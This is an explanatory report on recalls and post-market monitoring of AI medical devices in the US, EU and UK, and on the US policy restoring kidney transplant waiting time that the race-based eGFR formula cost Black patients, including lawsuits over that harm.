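In a US recall, a company removes or corrects a product that breaks the laws the FDA enforces, so a recalled AI device may stay in use while the company fixes it. Companies start nearly all recalls themselves, but the FDA can order one if a company fails to act on a device that endangers health (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025, *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*).

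The FDA can recall a model only if it counts as a medical device. US law excludes some clinical decision-support software from that category, and one test is whether the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. An opaque model seems more likely than a short formula to fail this test and so come under the FDA's authority. Other regulators can sometimes act where the FDA does not, as New York regulators did over the care-management score that predicted cost.

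Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls, affecting 60 of the devices (6.3%). Of the recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 for delayed or lost functions. About 43% came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly twice the rate for all devices that use the same route to market. Companies had not resolved 108 of the recalls, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years.

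Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used data up to August 2024 and found that 43 of 903 devices had been subject to a recall. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. Recall rates varied with the type of device and the evidence behind it:

| Devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
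| No clinical study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

The evidence that clinical studies prevent recalls is mixed. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Ren and colleagues took other characteristics into account and found that missing information about a study was associated with a 39% higher rate of recall, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower to 252% higher. The difference in recalls between software alone and software with hardware was much clearer, so some recalls of "AI devices" may have had more to do with a faulty machine than with a faulty model.

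A device's clinical study may also have failed to check for harm to particular groups. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that 13 of the 43 recalled devices had clinical studies. Only one of those studies gave results by sex, and two gave them by age.

Chen, Teng and colleagues looked at the causes of 162 recalls of AI devices. Companies attributed 68 to software design and 7 to changes in the software or how they managed those changes, and were still investigating another 37.

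Recall counts are a poor measure of how often models harm patients. Someone has to notice a problem, connect it to the device and report it, which is hard when the harm is a slightly higher rate of a common complication. Lee and colleagues also could not count software updates that fixed faults but that companies did not call recalls. A model can also fail in one hospital because of local records or an unsuitable threshold but work well elsewhere.

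According to the FDA's summary of a committee meeting, an adviser, Thomas Radman, asked whether poor results at one site should lead to a full recall. Dreyer, who was presenting, suggested that the FDA consider giving local users some responsibilities, including checking the device at their site. This would suit local failures better than a national recall, although a small hospital might not have the staff to do it.

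Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could issue clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. If the data didn't arrive, the device would come off the market without anyone having to prove harm first. But a useful device could also disappear because its maker had not finished a trial.

### Preapproved changes and generative AI

Fixing a device can be slow if every change needs a new review. In a predetermined change control plan, a company describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A plan can speed up retraining, but only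 for changes the company foresaw. A harmful update could also pass the approved test if that test compares the new version with outcomes that the old one influenced.

Generative AI makes changes harder to anticipate. A device may use a language model from another company, which could update the model even if the device maker changes nothing. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on such devices, asking how manufacturers should detect and evaluate these updates and who should monitor the devices in use. For monitoring, the FDA suggested repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of outputs, and watching for declining performance.

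Most importantly, the agency suggested it might accept more uncertainty before authorising a device in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would be much safer for errors that clinicians can see at once than for a small rise in deaths a year later, which would take longer to detect.

Lenz writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers. She adds that the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade, although its guidance already allows it for other devices. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether the agency has the necessary authority, and states that it is not guidance. Comments on it closed on 19 October.

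The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but it told MedTech Dive after the paper came out that none of them used generative AI. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that, in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the agency hopes to draft guidance on generative AI and finalise guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use.

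### Tracking devices across hospitals

A single hospital may have too few patients to detect a problem, and the FDA has no central way of tracking how AI devices perform after authorisation. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that it had won an FDA contract to monitor these devices in real-world use. According to Yesil, ECRI will set up an advisory group of US hospitals, analyse 12 months of data, and publish dashboards and evaluation reports. It is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so it will not have results soon. Yesil describes the project as building infrastructure rather than enforcement. If a dashboard showed that a device was failing, a hospital, the manufacturer or the FDA would still have to act.

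ECRI also runs a Problem Reporting Network, which has collected confidential reports about medical devices since 1972 and now has a separate route for AI errors. Its experts investigate each report and can issue hazard warnings to hospitals, manufacturers and regulators. These reports are good for catching obvious failures, such as a tool that attaches one patient's results to another patient's record. They are unlikely to reveal that a model has raised a complication rate from 2% to 3%, because no single case would look suspicious.

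Other groups have proposed ways to share evidence. The Coalition for Health AI plans to let health systems publish the results of agreed measurements in a national registry, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*. The Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, recommends retesting devices periodically without requiring companies to show hospitals their code or hospitals to show companies their patients' data. That would remove two common reasons for refusing to share evidence, but a device could still pass a retest even if staff used it badly.

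### Europe and the United Kingdom

European Union device law already requires manufacturers to issue safety notices when they correct a device. Ren and colleagues searched the websites of regulators in 18 European countries, including the UK, and found 179 such notices about 39 of the 903 AI devices.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to let the people overseeing them override an output or halt the system. But an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Until then, a European hospital that wants a reliable way to switch a model off may have to require one in the contract.

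The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, is also moving towards oversight throughout a device's life. Newsroom America reports that the MHRA planned to present this approach to the device industry in October 2026, along with its AI Airlock, a scheme for testing new AI devices under the regulator's supervision, and closer cooperation with the FDA. Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US all shifted oversight of medical AI from approval towards real-world use during 2026. He expects patients to benefit only if governments enforce the monitoring and someone pays for it.

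## Repairing harm to patients already affected

Switching off or correcting a model protects future patients, but it doesn't help those who have already missed treatment they needed or had treatment they didn't. To help them, a hospital first has to find them, usually through a look-back, which is a search of past records for patients affected by a faulty test, rule or model.

The hospital can reverse some harms. If a score based on cost kept a patient out of a care-management programme, the programme can enrol her now. Other harms are permanent, but money can partly make up for them. If a surgeon removed part of a man's lung because software had misclassified a scar as cancer, a payment could replace his lost wages and cover his care. If an intensive care patient died after doctors withdrew life support because a score had wrongly classed his case as hopeless, nothing can help him, though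 his family might get an explanation, an apology or money.

A US repair to the waiting list for kidney transplants was the first of its kind on a national scale, according to a researcher quoted in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026). The harm came from a published regression formula with a few inputs rather than an opaque model, so hospitals had advantages that they would often lack with a learned model.

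### A formula that made kidneys look healthier

Doctors judge kidney disease by how fast the kidneys filter the blood. Measuring this directly is difficult, so they estimate it from creatinine, age and sex. A healthy young adult has an estimate above 90. In the United States, patients on the transplant list start gaining waiting time when their estimate falls to 20 or when they begin dialysis, and waiting time largely determines who is offered a kidney.

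For about two decades, the standard formulas for estimating kidney function also used race. A 1999 formula raised the estimate by 21% for Black patients, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026). The formula's developers justified this by saying that Black people have more muscle on average, which Obayemi and colleagues call a misconception. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* reports that a 2009 formula raised the estimate by 15.9%.

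Suppose two patients have the same age, sex and creatinine, and the 2009 formula gives each an estimate of 18 before it considers race. The patient who isn't Black starts gaining waiting time. The Black patient doesn't, because her estimate becomes 18 × 1.159 = 20.9. The same would happen to any Black patient with an unadjusted estimate between about 17.3 and 20. If her unadjusted estimate fell by 1.5 points a year, she would take almost two years to get through that range.

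Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and estimated the median delay at 1.9 years. They also found that the usual estimates were a poor match for directly measured kidney function. Kidney specialists argued for years over whether dropping race would improve or worsen the estimates, and in 2021 an expert task force recommended dropping it.

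The 2009 CKD-EPI equation multiplied estimated kidney function by 1.159 for Black patients. This number was published, so nobody had to audit a neural network to find it, yet the US transplant system allowed its use until 2022.

### Restoring lost waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US transplant rules, banned race-based estimates of kidney function from 27 July 2022. This corrected the formula for new patients but left those already waiting where they were in the queue. A second policy, effective 5 January 2023, gave every kidney transplant programme a year to search the records of the Black patients on its list and apply to restore the waiting time those patients had lost.

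Under the rules in *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)* (Poff, 2022), a patient qualified if a dated laboratory result was above 20 with the race factor and no higher than 20 without it. For example, a woman who started dialysis in 2020 might have a 2017 laboratory report showing an estimate of 22 with the factor and 19 without. Her waiting time would now start in 2017. Results of 14 and 11 would not qualify her, because both are below 20.

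Some committee members wanted to exclude patients who had first qualified through dialysis, arguing that doctors refer patients of every race too late. The committees included these patients anyway, because the race factor could have caused a late referral.

The committees also considered giving everyone the same credit but decided that patients' losses varied too much. *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2023) shows that in the first six months, a quarter of the patients who got time back received 0.9 years or less, a quarter received at least 2.8 years, and one received 16.4. A flat credit of 1.7 years, the median, would have given that patient far too little and moved some people who had lost nothing ahead of others on the list. But it would have reached people whose old results nobody could find.

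### More transplants for Black patients

In March 2026, Khazanchi and colleagues published a study of the policy in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. According to HealthDay (2026), 21,119 candidates had time restored between January 2023 and June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years. The researchers compared the level and trend of transplant rates before and after the policy began. Among Black candidates, the transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month. It fell just as fast among other candidates, so there is no sign that the benefit to Black patients wore off.

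The rate for other candidates did not change significantly when the policy began. Doctors commenting on the study took this as evidence against the fear that helping Black patients would hurt others. That goes a little too far, because when the number of kidneys is fixed, an extra transplant for one patient means one fewer for someone else. Khazanchi himself cautioned that more kidneys had become available. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) shows 11% more kidney transplants in the two years after the July 2022 ban than in the two years before. Other patients might have received somewhat more of those kidneys without the policy, although this would not make it unfair to give the kidneys to people who should have been ahead of them.

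By June 2025, 7,484 of the patients with restored waiting time had received a kidney, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). That is about 35% of them, and some would have had a transplant by then anyway.

Obayemi and colleagues write that the restored time "undoubtedly saved the lives" of Black patients. This is plausible, since people generally live longer with a transplant than on dialysis, but the early figures don't show it. In *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024) followed candidates for 14 months after the policy began. Deaths on the waiting list were falling, with no apparent difference between Black patients and others. Most of the patients with restored time were still waiting, so a benefit could still appear.

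### Patients the repair missed

Nobody knows what share of eligible patients nationwide got their waiting time back. Oza reports 27% of Black patients, and *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) reports 32% of Black candidates' listings in the first year. Both figures seem to count people who had never lost any time. The committees had considered making hospitals submit a list of every Black candidate they judged eligible or ineligible, but that would have required another round of public comment. They settled for a signed statement that each hospital had finished its search.

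Obayemi and colleagues give a fuller account of one large programme, at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago. UNOS, the nonprofit that operated the transplant network, identified 274 Black patients there for review:

| What happened | Patients |
|---|---|
| Time restored | 109 |
| No qualifying laboratory result found | 104 |
| Already removed from the list | 26 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Died | 9 |

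The hospital restored time to 109 of the 274 patients (40%). Another 104 had no qualifying result, and some of them may never have been eligible. Depending on how many were, the hospital reached between about half (109 of 213) and all of the eligible patients still waiting.

Many old results were hard to find because they came from emergency departments, local clinics or commercial laboratories whose records the transplant hospital couldn't access. Some health systems had reportedly erased old race-adjusted results that patients needed as evidence, perhaps to clean up their records. Other patients had no early results because they learned of their kidney disease only when they needed emergency dialysis.

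The repair therefore worked best for people who had seen doctors regularly. A patient who could rarely afford a blood test might have lost as many years but be unable to prove it. Khazanchi told Oza that the policy might even be making some inequities slightly worse for this reason. Hospitals also differed in how hard they searched for old records. Some asked patients' earlier doctors for help, and Obayemi and colleagues suggest paying staff to help patients request them.

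The policy covered only people on the waiting list. Precious McCowan, a kidney recipient who served on one of the committees behind it, said in UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* that many African Americans had died waiting for the chance to be listed. The policy also could not help patients who had already received a transplant after extra years on dialysis.

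The search itself also took time. Halfway through the year, Howell reports, only 12 of 232 programmes had confirmed that they were finished.

### What a learned model would make harder

The look-back needed two estimates for each old blood test, one with the race factor and one without. Large commercial laboratories had often printed both on the same report, so staff could read what the patient's estimate should have been from a ten-year-old printout.

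A hospital with the logs and version records could still reproduce an opaque model's original score. Working out what the score should have been would be harder, because there might be no single faulty number to remove, and retraining the model would change patients' scores for many reasons besides the fault. Suppose the threshold for a scan is 10%, and a patient's estimated risk goes from 9% under the old model to 12% under the new one. She might have missed a scan because of the fault, or the scores might differ only because two reasonable models can produce different results for the same patient, as the pneumonia models often did.

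Frequent updates make this worse. A creatinine result is one number with a date, and the formula for estimating kidney function from it changed only a few times in twenty years. A hospital model might have had five versions in two years, each with dozens of inputs, and several versions could have scored the same patient during one stay. If the inputs included free-text notes that staff later edited, the hospital would need the notes as they stood when the model scored the patient.

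The kidney rule was also automatic. Waiting time began when a patient's estimated kidney function was 20 or below, so a corrected estimate was enough to establish how much waiting time a listed patient had lost. Most clinical models only produce recommendations, which staff may not follow. Even if a hospital could prove that a sepsis alert should have sounded, it would not know whether the nurse would have acted on it.

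Finally, an administrator can restore lost waiting time by changing a date in a computer record, but can't do the same for antibiotics given late. This remedy also doesn't work for some allocation scores. The UK's liver-offering scheme, for example, ranks patients mainly by predicted survival, not by time waited. A cancer patient whom the old model had ranked too low could get a fairer score after the update, but there was no lost waiting time to restore.

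A hospital that cannot calculate each patient's loss could offer everyone scored by the faulty version of the model a less exact remedy, such as a free check-up, a new scan or a fixed payment. Some of the people helped would never have been harmed, but this matters much less for check-ups than for kidneys, because a hospital can usually provide more check-ups.

### Telling patients when the harm is statistical

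Northwestern could tell a patient that she had lost three years because of the formula, but often a hospital could say only that too many people died. In the trial of kidney-injury alerts, 59 patients who had the alert died at the two non-teaching hospitals, about 27 more than expected. If that result was not due to chance, the alert caused at least some of the 59 deaths, but nobody can say which. Because the review boards had not required consent, some families might first learn of the trial from a letter about the deaths.

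Such a letter could cause a lot of distress, the finding might be wrong, and the families can do nothing to change what happened. But relatives may have wondered for years why someone died, and they may have a legal claim that they will never make if nobody tells them.

When a hospital tells patients about a possible error should depend largely on what they can do with the information. If software may have missed cancers, a delay of a few months could be fatal, so the hospital should act on fairly weak evidence. It could reread the old scans first and contact only the people whose scans look suspicious, to avoid alarming the others. If nothing can be done for the patients, the hospital has more reason to confirm the finding before it writes to them. Once the finding is confirmed, staying silent would be hard to justify, and the letter should give the uncertainty in plain numbers.

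The kidney policy required hospitals to notify every candidate, whatever their race, before and after the search. In *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, Poff (2025) explains later changes to the policy, made partly because some programmes may not have been telling newer patients the result. Hospitals must now tell each candidate whether they found supporting records and applied for more time. If they applied, they must pass on the answer within ten business days.

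The new rules also apply retroactively to people who joined the list from January 2024 onwards. Several committees objected that contacting all of them would take staff away from other work. The committee in charge kept the requirement but gave hospitals a year to comply. Contacting patients is useful even when the hospital found no old results, because they can then look for the results themselves.

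### Who owes the repair

Researchers developed the kidney formula, laboratories reported its results, hospitals used them, and UNOS accepted them. Transplant hospitals had to do most of the repair because they had the patients and some of the records. That was sensible, but it doesn't settle who was to blame or who should pay. Restored waiting time doesn't compensate patients for years of dialysis or lost wages, and several have gone to court.

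Dexter Welch, a Black man with kidney failure, sued UNOS and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in a Tennessee case summarised by the legal research site Midpage (2025). Vanderbilt found a record from 2011 that would have qualified him without the race factor, and in late 2023 UNOS gave him back 2,417 days (6.6 years) of waiting time. By then he had been inactive on the list for about a year.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed Welch's request for an order against UNOS, because the formula was no longer in use and Welch already had his waiting time back. On his claim for past harm, Vanderbilt and UNOS said that he had sued too late, but the judge counted the time limit from December 2023, when, according to Welch, he learned how the formula had affected him. A hospital that never tells its patients about a faulty model might therefore face claims long after it stops using the model.

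The judge let discrimination claims against Vanderbilt and state-law claims against UNOS go forward, but rejected a claim against UNOS under Title VI, the federal law against racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal financial assistance. The judge regarded UNOS's federal money as payment for services rather than assistance. A federal judge in Georgia has since allowed another Black patient's Title VI suit against UNOS to proceed (Caulder 2026, *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit*), so the law is not settled.

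These claims depend partly on intent. Welch could argue that Vanderbilt and UNOS knew the formula treated Black patients differently, because the race factor was written into it. They replied that using the formula was standard medical practice. A patient harmed by an opaque model would have a harder time proving intent. The cost-based care-management score didn't use race, and a hospital could honestly say it didn't know a network was inferring race from X-rays. Laws on negligence or faulty products might suit such a case better, since they don't generally require proof that anyone meant to discriminate.

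### Proving that the formula caused the harm

Anthony Randall, a Los Angeles barber, sued UNOS and Cedars-Sinai hospital. He claims he would have received a kidney by 2022 without the race factor (Offner, 2025). A court can establish fairly easily how much waiting time he lost. To decide when he would have had a transplant, it would also need to know which kidneys became available, whether they matched him, who was ahead of him, and whether his surgeons would have accepted them.

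Randall also wants to represent 27,500 other patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Man sues UNOS, Cedars-Sinai over alleged racial bias in transplant priority*. Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026) reports that the judge was still considering whether to allow this in February 2026. A group case could settle shared questions, such as whether the formula was discriminatory, but it would not show which patients would have received a kidney sooner.

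When the only evidence of harm is statistical, the usual standard of proof can give strange results. US civil courts generally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. In the heart-rhythm trial, 63 patients died on two of the drugs, about 37 more than expected, so the drugs caused at least 58% of those deaths. The kidney-injury alerts caused at least 27 of 59 deaths, or 46%. If a court treated these percentages as the chance that the drug or the alert caused any one death, it could compensate all 63 families in the first case and none of the 59 in the second.

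A court could instead order the hospitals to pay every family in proportion to the probability that the alert caused the death. Some US states allow something similar in malpractice cases, when a doctor's mistake has reduced a patient's chance of survival. Each of the 59 families would then get 46% of full compensation. That would be too little for the families of people who died because of the alert and too much for the others, but the hospitals would pay for about 27 deaths instead of none.
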